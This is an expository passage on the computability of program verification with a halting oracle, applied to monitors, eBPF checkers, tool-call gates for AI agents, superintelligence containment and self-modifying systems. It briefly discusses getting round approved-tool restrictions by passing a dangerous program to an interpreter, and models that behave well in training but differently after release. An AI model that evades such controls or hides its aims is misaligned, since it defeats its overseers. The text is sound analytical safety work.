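Checking that something eventually happens can be as hard as checking fair termination, but Tsukada reports that a large class of such requirements is no harder to check. For any requirement in this class, whether all runs of a program meet it is a Π¹₁ question. The class includes every requirement that a finite-state machine can express, such as recurrence and persistence.

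Vardi's *Verification of concurrent programs* reduces such questions to termination. We write a second program that follows a run of the first and can go on forever only if that run violates the requirement. For example, suppose every request must eventually get a response. The second program first uses x := ? to choose a number n. If the first program makes no request at step n, the second program stops at that step. Otherwise, it stops when that request gets a response. Combining the two programs with the fair scheduler built from arbitrary choices gives a program that has an endless run exactly if some fair run of the first program leaves a request unanswered forever.

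### Requirements on the whole tree of runs

Some requirements concern the tree of possible runs rather than each run separately. For example, it must always remain possible to shut a program down. Whether this holds at some point in a run depends on all the ways the run could continue from there, including those that never happen.

Tsukada studied the general problem of deciding whether a program's tree meets a requirement written in the modal μ-calculus, a standard logic for such requirements. The logic can express both "every run ends", which is Π¹₁-complete, and "some run never ends", which is complete for the opposite class, Σ¹₁. The general problem is at least as hard as both, so it belongs to neither class.

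Tsukada also proved an upper limit on the problem's difficulty by showing that it is in the class Δ¹₂. Questions in this class can be written both as "is there an infinite sequence X such that for every infinite sequence Y…?" and as "for every X, is there a Y…?" Verification methods often translate the problem into pure logic, and Tsukada found that most of the logical problems they use are strictly harder than the original problem.

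Particular requirements on the tree can be much easier to verify. One example is the requirement that from every reachable state, some sequence of steps leads to shutdown. This means that every finite sequence of choices can be extended to a finite sequence that ends in shutdown. A single number can code a finite sequence, so this is only a Π2 question.

K cannot decide this requirement in general. Suppose a program repeatedly lets its user either add 1 to a number n or move on. When the user moves on, the program runs r on n and shuts down if r halts. If r never halts on 37, the program can never shut down once the user moves on at 37. The program therefore meets the requirement exactly when r halts on every input. A verifier can still use K to confirm a violation by going through the reachable states and asking, for each one, whether a search for a path to shutdown ever halts.

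Limiting the number of steps can let K decide the question. Suppose the requirement is that from every reachable state, some sequence of at most 100 steps leads to shutdown. If each step has finitely many options, an ordinary program can check any given state by trying all such sequences. The only unbounded quantifier left is "for every reachable state", so the question is Π1 and K decides it with one query. The limit may not help if a step can have infinitely many options. For example, a program might shut down only when the user types a number that passes some test, and there is no limit to how many numbers a checker might have to try.

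The requirement ensures only that shutdown stays possible, and other processes may make the choices that prevent it. A stronger requirement is that from every reachable state, an operator can force a shutdown whatever the other processes choose. If every step has finitely many options, König's lemma implies that an operator who can force a shutdown can do so within some fixed number of steps, so whether a program meets the stronger requirement is also a Π2 question. If steps can have infinitely many options, the question is at least as hard as any Π¹₁ question. When the operator has no choices to make, the question is whether the program shuts down on every run.

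### Schedulers with a known rule or a bound

Harel's theorem concerns all fair schedulers at once. The question becomes easier if we know more about the scheduler. The table shows the level of "every run ends" for a program with a fixed number of processes and one fixed input, where only the scheduler makes choices.

| Assumption about the scheduler | Level |
|---|---|
| Processes take turns in strict rotation | Σ1 |
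| Any order of turns is possible | Σ1 |
| No ready process waits more than 1,000 turns | Σ1 |
| No ready process waits longer than some unknown bound | Π2 |
| The scheduler is fair | Π¹₁ |

Strict rotation allows only one run, so K decides by definition whether the program ends. If turns can come in any order, K can still decide whether every run ends, but the answer is no for many useful programs, including the one with the flag. With a limit of 1,000 turns, an ordinary program can discard any sequence of turns that breaks the limit, and König's lemma applies to the rest.

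Hoenicke and colleagues object to verifying a program with one particular scheduler, because the result may not hold for another. As a compromise, Alur and Henzinger assume that each run has some limit on how long a ready process waits, but not that the limit is known. They justify this by arguing that any real scheduler that does not use randomness has finitely many states, so it must have such a limit if it is fair.

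Under this assumption, the only unbounded choice is the limit itself, which a program can choose once at the start. Every run ends if, for every limit k, there is an n such that all runs that respect k end within n steps. This is a Π2 question, so K′ can decide it and K can confirm that a program fails. If the program with the flag runs r on x after B lowers the flag, every run with a limit ends exactly when r halts on every input. K cannot decide whether r does, so it cannot decide whether every run with a limit ends.

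A program can end under every fixed limit on how long a process waits for its turn and still have an endless fair run. In an example adapted from Alur and Henzinger, one process keeps adding 1 to a number y, and a second process stops the program if the second process gets a turn when y is not a power of two. A fair scheduler can keep the program going forever by running the second process only when y is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But the waits between those turns double each time, so they eventually exceed any fixed limit.

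The compromise does not cover schedulers that use randomness. Alur and Henzinger point out that if a scheduler picks one of two processes at random at each step, the run is fair with probability 1 but has probability 0 of respecting any limit. A more natural requirement for such a scheduler is that the program end with probability 1, and whether it does is a Π2 question.

If a program has finitely many possible states, verifying it under fairness needs no oracle. Alur and Henzinger show that for such programs it makes no difference whether we assume fairness or an unknown limit, and that existing algorithms can check either. An endless run must keep returning to some of the same states, so a checker can look for a loop that a fair scheduler could repeat forever. Weak fairness allows a loop to repeat forever only if each process either gets a turn or is unready at some point in it. Suppose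 the counter x in the program with the flag has 64 bits and returns to 0 after its highest value. The program's only loop then has 2^64 states, and B is ready throughout it but never gets a turn. A fair scheduler can't repeat this loop forever, so every fair run ends.

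## What the oracle adds to monitors, conservative checkers and time limits

Even programs with infinitely many possible states don't always need an oracle. K would give an exact verdict on every program before it runs, but engineers often settle for less. They watch a program and stop it just before a violation, rewrite it so that it cannot commit one, refuse every program they can't prove safe, or limit how long a program may run. K's practical value depends on how much it adds to these methods.

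### Watching a program and stopping it

Hamlen and colleagues classify security policies by which mechanisms can enforce them. A static checker accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and must always reach the correct verdict in finite time. It can therefore enforce exactly the policies that an ordinary program can decide, such as "terminates within 100 steps" or "writes no output in the first 20 steps".

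A monitor runs alongside the program and intervenes when the next step would violate the policy, for example by stopping the program before it writes to the boot sector. It only has to look one step ahead, so it can protect the boot sector from every program, even though no ordinary program can decide which programs would ever write there. Hamlen and colleagues show that every policy a monitor can enforce is Π1, and K decides all Π1 policies.

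The monitor already prevents violations of a ban like this one. With K, we could also know before launch whether the program would ever attempt one. That is useful if stopping halfway is disruptive, since a monitor may intervene arbitrarily late in a run, and someone may then have to undo the program's work so far. Monitors also usually slow programs down.

A monitor must also be protected from the program it checks, because a program that can corrupt the monitor can defeat it, as Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies*. A verifier with K finishes before the program starts, so the program cannot interfere with it. Schneider also notes that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "sending" covers every way the program could send one. A verifier with K still needs the same complete definition.

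### When stopping is harmful or too late

K can decide some Π1 policies that a monitor cannot enforce. For example, a monitor that can intervene only by terminating the program cannot enforce the policy that the program never terminates. One might impose such a policy on the controller of a life-support machine.

Schneider considers a policy that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, since any violation shows after a finite time. But stopping the program doesn't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing and a stopped program serves nobody. If the policy sets the limit in program steps instead, stopping does prevent a violation, although it doesn't help whoever is waiting. K could check the seconds-based policy before launch, provided that the program's text and a model of the hardware determine how long each step takes.

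A monitor sometimes detects a violation too late to prevent the harm. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. Once a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service may lend it to another program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after this announcement. A monitor can detect such a use, but by then two programs may have the resource at the same time.

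To act in time, the monitor would have to determine, at the moment of the announcement, whether the run could use the resource again. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem. A monitor with K could solve it with one query and block the announcement if it might be false. In this case, K lets the monitor prevent the harm as well as predict it.

### Rewriting a program without judging it

A rewriter changes a program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues require the new program to always obey the policy, and to be equivalent to the original if the original already obeyed it. Rewriting can build a monitor into the program's own code, for example by adding a check before each step that might write to the boot sector.

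Rewriting can also enforce some policies that are not Π1. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and programs can request a list of its contents. A program obeys the policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. Like other forms of secrecy, this requirement compares two runs, and K cannot decide it.

A monitor cannot enforce the policy by running the program both with and without the secret file, because the two runs may do the same things at different speeds and the monitor might have to wait without limit for one to catch up. A rewriter can enforce it by replacing the command that lists the directory with one that leaves out the secret file. This change stops programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect the behavior of programs that would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which kind of program it is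 changing.

K can also decide some policies that no ordinary rewriter can enforce. One such policy requires a program to halt on at least one input. Here, two programs count as equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. Suppose a rewriter could enforce this policy. Given any program p, we write a program p′ that takes a number i and an input x and runs p on x for i steps. If p halts within those steps, p′ halts too. Otherwise, p′ loops forever. We then apply the rewriter to p′. The rewritten program must halt on some input, so a search will find an i and an x on which it halts.

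We now run p on x for i steps. If p halts, we know that it halts on at least one input. If p doesn't halt within i steps, then p′ loops on i and x but the rewritten program halts, so the rewriter has changed the behaviour of p′. It may do so only if p′ violated the policy by never halting, which means that p never halts on any input. An ordinary program could therefore decide whether p halts on at least one input, which is impossible. With K, a rewriter can decide whether a program halts on at least one input and replace only the programs that never halt.

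| Policy | Ordinary static checker | Monitor | Ordinary rewriter | Static checker with K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminates within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file were absent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No | Yes |

### A gate on an agent's actions

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to AI agents, language models that act by calling tools, for example to send an email or transfer money. A gate allows or blocks each proposed call before it takes effect. Ray requires the gate to stop every policy violation without interfering with any compliant sequence of calls. The calls cannot be undone, and the gate receives correct answers to a fixed list of questions about each one, such as whether an email contains personal data.

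Under these assumptions, a gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and a program can use those answers to decide, for any finite sequence of calls, whether it is still acceptable. (The theorem excludes policies that no sequence satisfies.) A daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access both meet this condition. The policy "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the gate has to allow a payment that may still be confirmed and cannot take it back if no confirmation follows.

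A gate that had K and the agent's complete program could do somewhat better. When the agent proposed a payment, the gate could use K to check whether a confirmation would follow whatever inputs arrived. If each input has finitely many possible values, this is a Σ1 question by König's lemma. The gate would still block some payments that would have been confirmed, because confirmation may depend on unpredictable inputs.

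K could also check the policies themselves for rules that no sequence of calls can break, which are probably mistakes. Whether some finite sequence of calls breaks a rule is a Σ1 question, so K decides it. Ray proves that no ordinary program can detect every unbreakable rule if the policy language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, because two such counters can simulate any program. Without K, one can use a restricted language that Ray describes, which still covers caps and revocation and lets an ordinary program make this check.

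Another weakness of such gates is that a fallible judge often supplies the answers about each call, and K does not help with this. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate that used a small language model as its judge reduced successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. But it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

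### Refusing programs that a checker cannot prove safe

Many practical verifiers avoid the halting problem by sometimes giving no verdict. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, defines a verifier as a program that always stops with the answer "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it answers "true" only for programs that have the property being checked. The paper proves a version of Rice's theorem, which states that for any nontrivial behavioural property, no sound verifier answers "true" for every program that has it.

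K would remove the "don't know" answers for prohibitions, but not for every task engineers give such tools. Cousot and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a proposed statement about a program, from analysis, which has to find a true one. They prove that analysis is strictly harder if there are infinitely many possible statements. For example, a verifier with K can decide whether all of a program's outputs lie between 1 and 5, but it cannot always find the smallest range that contains them all, because it would have to determine whether the outputs have an upper limit, which is a Σ2-complete question.

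The Linux kernel's verifier is a conservative checker for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into the kernel. It admits a program only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and terminates on every input. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes up u bytes, the second can take up at most 800 − u, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks only a separate range for each quantity. It calculates that the second record starts between 0 and 800 and is at most 800 bytes long, so the record might reach byte 1,600.

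Developers lose time to such refusals. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to popular eBPF projects after the verifier rejected safe programs. Some refusals are easy to fix. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) presents five safe programs that the verifier rejects because of an unsafe step on a branch that can never run. A small change to the verifier lets it recognise these branches and accept all five programs.

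Proof-carrying code is a more general remedy. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. For the program with two records, a 33-step, 852-byte proof establishes that the second record never passes byte 800. Cai and colleagues report that two such systems have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

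However, the proof checker must also be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the existing checker and showed that an attacker could forge proofs that made the kernel accept unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement and proved in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs. K avoids this problem only because it is correct by definition.

### The safe programs that a checker leaves out

Proofs cannot eliminate all the refusals, because no sound proof system can certify q, the program we built earlier that searches for a proof of its own safety. Pérez-Acle uses q to show how short an uncertified program can be. If the proof checker is n bits long, q is also about n bits long, because it consists of the checker and a fixed amount of extra code.

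There are always infinitely many omitted programs. If there were finitely many, we could list them, and the system and the list together would confirm every safe program and no unsafe one, which is impossible. Randomising the checker does not help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker gave the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program, an ordinary program could always give the right verdict.

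Omitting safe programs matters only if someone needs them. Pérez-Acle therefore distinguishes the safe programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit or refuse. An ordinary gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can admit every required program and no unsafe one if and only if some decidable set contains all the required programs and no unsafe ones. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, the set only has to be confirmable.

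For example, suppose the gatekeeper must admit every program that consists of two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. These programs are all safe, and the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text, so it doesn't need K. It would need K if it had to admit every safe program.

Making some admissions optional doesn't always avoid this problem. Suppose users mark each request to run a program as mandatory or optional, and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program in a mandatory request. It may refuse all optional requests, including infinitely many safe ones. But any safe program can appear in a mandatory request, so the gatekeeper must still be able to confirm the safety of every safe program, which no ordinary gatekeeper can do.

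A simple list can also reject many safe programs, even where an exact check is possible. Pérez-Acle classified every machine in a small family exactly, then tested a rule that admits only machines with no forbidden action. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

### Time limits and finite memory

A time limit makes safety decidable. If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can run it for that long and see whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right, even one that analyses the code instead of running it, must spend T steps on some program, up to a constant factor.

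Suppose D is such a checker. Let d be a program that runs D on d's own text with the limit T. If D classifies d as safe, d opens the safe, and otherwise d does nothing. If D finished early enough for d to act within the limit, its verdict would be wrong in both cases. So D must take about the whole time limit to check d. The program d can be very short, because it contains only fixed code and the number T, which takes about log₂ T bits.

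Pérez-Acle tested this construction on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong about their own adversaries at every limit. They included one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction. A checker that is faster than the full run on every program must therefore sometimes err or give no verdict. One that is always right can take as long as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action.

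Finite memory has a similar effect. A program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it has not opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never open it. A checker can decide safety by running the program for 2^m steps. With 64 bits, this would take about 585 years at a billion steps per second. The same construction shows that any checker that is always right needs a number of steps proportional to 2^m for some program about m bits long. It also needs at least about m bits of memory, since otherwise d could run it in the memory available.

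K would remove this delay. The verifier writes a program that runs p for the allowed number of steps and halts only if p opens the safe, and K reports in one step whether that program halts. The program d does not refute this verifier, because d is an ordinary program and cannot run a verifier that uses K. If the programs under test could also use K, the same construction would work again, and the verifier would have to spend about the whole limit on some of them.

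K can speed up the answer to any other decidable question in the same way. The verifier writes a program that works out the answer, however slowly, and halts only if the answer is yes, then asks K whether that program halts. For programs with finite memory, this covers safety, liveness and fair termination, all of which ordinary algorithms can decide given enough time. On real computers, then, K's advantage is speed, assuming queries are fast. If a query took as long as running the program being checked, K would be no faster than a sandbox.

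### How often a short test misses a violation

These lower bounds concern the worst program for each checker. Pérez-Acle reused the 2.2 million random programs from his secrecy experiment to find out how often a short test fails on programs that nobody designed to defeat it. He had generated 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine whose registers hold whole numbers.

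He counted a program as safe only if he had conclusive evidence, for example that it halted without a violation, returned to an earlier state or contained no forbidden instruction. He did not treat a time-out as evidence of safety, and he left out programs whose safety he could not settle. Only 1.6% of the random programs were unsafe, and the table shows how many of these a fixed-length test wrongly passed.

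| Length of test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 steps | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 steps | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 steps | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | None |

The 8-step test caught every unsafe program with four instructions, and its error rate rose steadily with program length. At every length, the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6, and the latest in the sample came at step 123. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1, and every unsafe one had its first violation by step 6.

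For random programs like these, K would find hardly any violations that a 128-step test misses. But the rates depend on how Pérez-Acle generated the programs, and he warns that they do not estimate how deployed AI agents behave or how common deceptive programs are. A programmer who knows the length of the test can easily defeat it. One of Pérez-Acle's designs counts down from a chosen number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3. With d = 2,047, the program passes a test of 4,096 steps and opens the safe on the next step. A larger d defeats a longer test, but K would detect the violation with one query for any d.

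## Putting an AI system to the oracle

K answers questions about a program's text. An AI system includes a neural network, the software that feeds it text, the tools it can use, and surroundings that respond to what it does. Before querying K, a verifier has to decide which of these parts belong to the program.

### Where undecidability enters

A neural network on its own raises no halting problem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a feed-forward network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so every pass from input to output ends. If the input has L bits, an ordinary program can check all 2^L inputs, given enough time.

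A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, in each pass, and other software runs it in a loop. The model can read only a fixed amount of text at once. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) shows that what the system can compute depends on how the software handles longer texts. If the software replaces older text with a summary, the system needs only a constant amount of working memory. If it instead keeps the text in a queue, removing one token from the front and adding one at the end in each pass, the system can do exactly what a computer can do with memory proportional to the length of its input. If the model can use an external memory or run code, the system can carry out any computation, and with a tool that runs code, this is true however weak the model is.

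The table shows what a verifier needs in each case to decide whether the system ever takes a forbidden action.

| How the system handles long texts | On one given input | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises older text | Ordinary program | Ordinary program |
| Keeps a queue of fixed length | Ordinary program | K |
| Uses unlimited memory or runs code | K | K |

The queue never gets longer, so the system has finitely many states on any one input, and an ordinary program can check that input by running the system until it stops or repeats a state. But inputs can be arbitrarily long, so the program can't check them all this way. For any program e and input w, we can build a queue system that treats its input as a transcript of e running on w, checks the transcript, and takes the forbidden action if the transcript is correct and ends with e halting. This system is safe on every input exactly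 if e never halts on w.

If the model can sometimes add two tokens to its text for each one removed, the text can grow and serve as unlimited memory. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a prompt that makes Meta's Llama 4 correctly follow all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any program. They got the same result with untrained networks with random weights by training a code that translates the system's symbols for the network.

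Safety can be undecidable even for an agent with very little intelligence. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that asks a computer to run a program p on the user's input and requests a dangerous program if p returns an answer. The agent is unsafe on an input exactly when p halts on that input. If p always halted, the agent would be unsafe on every input, and no oracle would be needed to see this. The paper also shows that limiting running time, the size of stored values and context length together makes safety decidable, provided that a program can recognise dangerous requests. Removing any one of these limits makes safety undecidable again. Real systems have all three, so for them K's advantage is speed, as with other finite machines.

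### Every input or a modelled environment

An agent's next action depends on the inputs it receives from its environment. A verifier can require that the agent never take the forbidden action on any stream of inputs. Alternatively, it can combine the agent with a program that simulates the environment and ask the oracle about the combined program.

The first requirement is Π1, and K decides it with the one-query check, which tries every finite beginning of an input stream. But almost any useful agent fails this requirement. Suppose a controller must never have two valves open at once. Its input stream contains everything that its code does not determine, including whether valve A closes on command and what the sensor on valve A shows. In some streams, valve A jams open while its sensor shows it as closed, so a controller that opens valve B after commanding valve A to close breaks the rule.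 Similarly, an assistant that installs software on request will install malware if every source it consults vouches for it, and in some input streams they all do. K would correctly classify these systems as unsafe, but it would classify nearly all their competitors as unsafe too.

The second approach is to write an ordinary program E that takes the agent's outputs and computes its next inputs. In the example, E could track each valve's position, close a valve two seconds after the command, and report the position accurately. The agent and E together form one ordinary program with no outside input. The bad event is a state of E in which both valves are open, and one query decides whether it ever happens, even if the two programs run forever.

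E can leave some details open. For example, it can allow a valve to take between one and five seconds to close, or one of three sensors to be wrong at any time. The search then tries every sequence of choices that E permits, and the question is still Π1. Language models usually sample their tokens at random, which Franco and Gershenson represent by giving the agent random bits as extra input. If the verifier treats these bits as coin tosses, K can decide whether the chance of the bad event is at most a stated limit. In each case, the verdict applies to the real system only as far as E is accurate.

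### The containment argument

The best-known application of the halting problem to AI concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no algorithm can reliably contain such a machine. A containment procedure must decide whether the machine's program R would harm humans when run on an input D, then block R if it would and allow it to run otherwise.

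Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every R and D. They use the same kind of construction that showed a perfect safety checker would decide halting. Their program runs another program in isolation and then carries out an explicit harmful action, so it harms humans if and only if the other program halts.

This result concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that the state of the world can supply any program as input, and that the machine's language includes a harmful action. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

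The assumption is too weak for this conclusion. For example, an interpreter can simulate any program it receives and still be plainly harmless if it never lets that program act on the outside world. Whether a fixed machine causes harm becomes undecidable if its actions depend on the outcome of an arbitrary simulation, as they do for the agent that makes its dangerous request once p returns.

K removes the obstacle even for such machines. If a program can recognise when harm occurs in the combined system of R and its surroundings, a containment procedure can use the one-query check to find out whether R causes harm on D, then block R or let it run. R's intelligence makes no difference, because K is correct about every ordinary program.

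Alfonseca and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence is harder, in terms of computability, than the busy beaver problem. That problem is to decide whether a given n-state machine, started on a blank tape, halts and leaves at least as many symbols as any other n-state machine that halts. A verifier with K can decide this in two queries, one more than it needs for recognisable harm. It first asks whether the machine halts. If so, it runs the machine, counts the symbols, and asks whether a search for an n-state machine that halts with more symbols would ever succeed.

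Some choices of bad event still lead to questions that K cannot decide. Franco and Gershenson count an agent as unsafe if it ever requests a program that computes the same function as some known dangerous program. If the known program halts on every input, K cannot always decide whether even a single requested program matches it, because this is program equivalence. Checking requests can also miss a danger, since Franco and Gershenson show that an agent restricted to approved tools can pass the dangerous program as data to an approved interpreter. Both problems disappear if the bad event is something that happens when the program runs, such as the deletion of a backup. One query to K is then enough, whichever tool the agent used.

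### Particular programs and guaranteed halting

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that developers need to judge the particular program they are building, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers can also write programs to be easier to verify, and could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

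Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, but think that a machine capable of helping with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted enough. The halting problem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but leaves open whether a powerful system can have a design that people can verify. CSER also concedes that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice. With K, the program would not need a special design to be verified, because K would work as well on a tangled program as on a transparent one.

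Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Software already cuts off a language model's answer at a set number of tokens, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may run forever. To prevent this, they suggest a counter for the whole system, or an internal mechanism that forces the model into a final state. A judge function can then check whether each output is acceptable for its input, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. They claim only that halting makes alignment decidable, and stress that it does not make a system aligned.

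That claim needs a further condition, because some questions about programs are undecidable even when all the programs are guaranteed to halt. For example, suppose a system takes a number n, runs a program e for n steps, and outputs a forbidden message if e has halted by then. The system always halts, but deciding whether it outputs the message for some n means deciding whether e halts. The claim holds if the system has only finitely many possible inputs, as a network that reads L bits does. K makes this condition unnecessary, since one query can cover infinitely many inputs.

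K cannot decide in general whether an agent stops on every input, but a counter that ends every run after a million steps guarantees that it does. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a score and subtracting a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is less reliable than a counter, because the penalty stops the agent only if the agent acts to maximise the score.

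### Systems that rewrite themselves

If a system rewrites itself, a verdict on one version may not apply to the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification by an ordinary program Φ that always halts and computes the text of the next version from the text of any given version. Starting from x₀, the system becomes x₁ = Φ(x₀), then x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on.

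He considers whether a version and its successor either both meet a requirement or both fail it. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain requirements and choices of Φ, no algorithm can always answer this question. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

His theorem assumes that a program that does nothing fails the requirement, so it doesn't cover prohibitions, but a similar result holds for them. Let Φ add an instruction to open the safe once the program has finished. Any version that silently runs some program e on an input w and then stops is safe, but its successor opens the safe if e halts on w. So even when we know that the present version is safe, no algorithm can always determine whether the next one will be.

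K can determine this with one query. It can also decide whether any successor, however remote, ever opens the safe. All the successors are safe if, for every t, every input n and every number of steps s, version x_t does not open the safe on input n within s steps. An ordinary program can check this for any given t, n and s by applying Φ t times to x₀ and then running the result on n for s steps. The three "for all"s can be combined into one, so the claim that no successor ever opens the safe is still Π1. The one-query check still works if the search adds a new version in each round.

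The question is still Π1 if we relax the assumptions about Φ. If computing a successor never finishes, there are no later versions to check, and the search can continue testing the versions it has. If each successor also depends on what the system has learned, the search also tries every finite history of inputs. A self-modifying system is in effect one program that runs its current text, so self-modification does not raise the level of the question for prohibitions.

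If K cannot decide a requirement for a single version, it cannot decide it for the whole line of successors either. Gumbau Mezquita's example is the requirement that a program answer every input. Whether this holds is a Π2 question both for one version and for the whole line, so K′ can decide it but K cannot.

His conclusion about systems that have stopped changing does not follow from the theorem. Suppose version t of a system prints the number t and halts. The system's behaviour changes with every version, yet we can easily prove that no version opens the safe. Even with K, it can be harder to tell whether a system has stopped changing than whether it will stay safe. Suppose the present version returns 0 on every input, and the next version runs a program r on the input, then returns 0, and makes no further changes. The two versions behave alike if and only if r halts on every input, which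 K cannot decide.

Gumbau Mezquita, also replying to Melo and colleagues, accepts that an algorithm can check any one finite system, but argues that a guarantee must cover every finite configuration that self-modification might produce. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. But an ordinary program can check a statement in any given finite structure, so whether the statement holds in all of them is a Π1 question, which K can decide.

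Another response is to have a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. According to Gumbau Mezquita, an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so no algorithm can certify that the supervisor will remain correct as it changes. Every finite chain then has an uncertified supervisor at the top.

K would make the chain unnecessary, but it could also check one for mistakes. The first supervisor counts as making a mistake if it approves a system that later does the forbidden thing. A search can recognise such a mistake by running the supervisor until it approves a system, then running that system until it does the forbidden thing. The second supervisor makes a mistake if it approves a first supervisor that makes one, and a search can recognise this in the same way. The claim that no supervisor in the chain ever makes such a mistake is therefore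 Π1, even for an infinite chain, if an ordinary program can generate the chain.

These impossibility claims apply only to algorithms, and a verifier with K can overcome them when the requirement is a prohibition. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that if a verifier observes each version on only finitely many inputs, a system can pass every check and misbehave on the other inputs. This does not affect K, because its answer covers all inputs. He also warns that a system that keeps running during checks will act for a time without a verdict. A verifier with K can avoid this by checking the whole line of successors before launch. The impossibility claims apply again if the AI can also consult K, because K does not decide halting for programs that use K.

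### Conduct and inner aims

All these questions concern what a system does, but people also worry about what it is trying to do. Outer alignment is the problem of stating the right objective, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue it. Melo and colleagues describe the possibility that training produces a model whose own objective agrees with the intended one during training but not after release.

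Their formal definition of inner alignment is nevertheless about behaviour. A system is aligned if the judge function approves every output it gives. If the judge function always returns a verdict, K decides this with one query, because a rejected output is a recognisable bad event. K would also detect a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, as long as the check covers the inputs that trigger the change, which a tester would have to guess.

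Two systems can behave identically on every input and still work differently. Suppose one system simply carries out its instructions. The other first calculates whether disobeying would bring it more money, finds on every input that it would not, and then carries out the same instructions. Since their outputs never differ, no question about their behavior can distinguish them.

K can distinguish them only if someone defines the difference as a checkable feature of the computation, for example by specifying which stored value represents the expected profit from disobeying. Whether the system ever calculates that value is then a Σ1 question, like whether it ever reaches any other recognisable internal state. But a trained network's internal values are not labelled, and nobody can query K about an aim without first defining it.

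Defining a system's goals by its behaviour avoids the need to interpret its internal values, but K may then be unable to decide whether the system has a given goal. If a system has a goal only when it eventually finds a way round every obstacle in some infinite class, then whether it has the goal is a Π2 question, which K cannot decide in general. Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that no algorithm can recognise superintelligence similarly depends on how superintelligence is defined. An ordinary program can check whether a machine passes a fixed list of timed tests, but even K cannot always decide whether the machine would eventually solve every problem in an infinite class.

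## What a formal specification of safety must contain

Harm, like an aim, needs a definition. Before a verifier can use K to check whether an AI system ever causes harm, someone has to write a formal specification, a statement of which runs are acceptable that is precise enough for a machine to check a program against it. K can then decide whether the system meets the specification, if the question is at a level K can handle. But K can't determine whether the specification expresses what its author meant, because that is not a question about whether a program halts.

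### Model, specification and verifier

A family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

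The program E that simulated the two valves was a simple world model, and "the valves are never both open" was a simple specification. K can replace only the verifier, and only partly, because it gives verdicts without proofs.

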